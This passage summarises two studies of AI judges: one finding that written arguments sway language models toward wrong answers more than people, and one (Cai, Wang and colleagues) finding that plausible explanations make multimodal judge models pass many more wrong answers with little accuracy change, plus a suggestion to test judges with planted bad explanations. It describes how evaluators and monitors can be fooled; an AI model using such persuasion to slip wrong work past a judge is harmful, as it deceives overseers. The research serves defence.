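Palta and colleagues found that written arguments made people more willing to accept wrong answers, and affected language models even more. They showed 17 models the same everyday questions and arguments that people saw. On the five-point scale, an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' average rating of that answer by 0.8 to 1.0 points, compared with just under 0.5 for people. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, so the researchers analysed OpenAI's models separately in case they favoured its style. The arguments swayed other developers' models about as much.

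In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images and text. The models judged answers to questions about images, with and without a supporting explanation.

| | Without explanation | With a plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

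Explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues separated this willingness from the ability to tell the two apart, which they measured as

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of correct answers rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With the averages in the table, *d′* is 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, so the models' ability to discriminate hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that the models were passing many more wrong answers.

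Arguments written to persuade, using 41 techniques, had no more effect than plain justifications. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no information about the question made the models slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation was not enough by itself to mislead them. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Telling the models to be cautious, or to answer the question themselves first, helped only some of them.

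Both experiments concerned answers, not the reasons for a label. A list of words contains no argument, so it may be less persuasive than prose. As with human judges, a developer could measure the risk by mixing in explanations known to be bad, such as ones that show a planted shortcut, and a language model could judge thousands of them.
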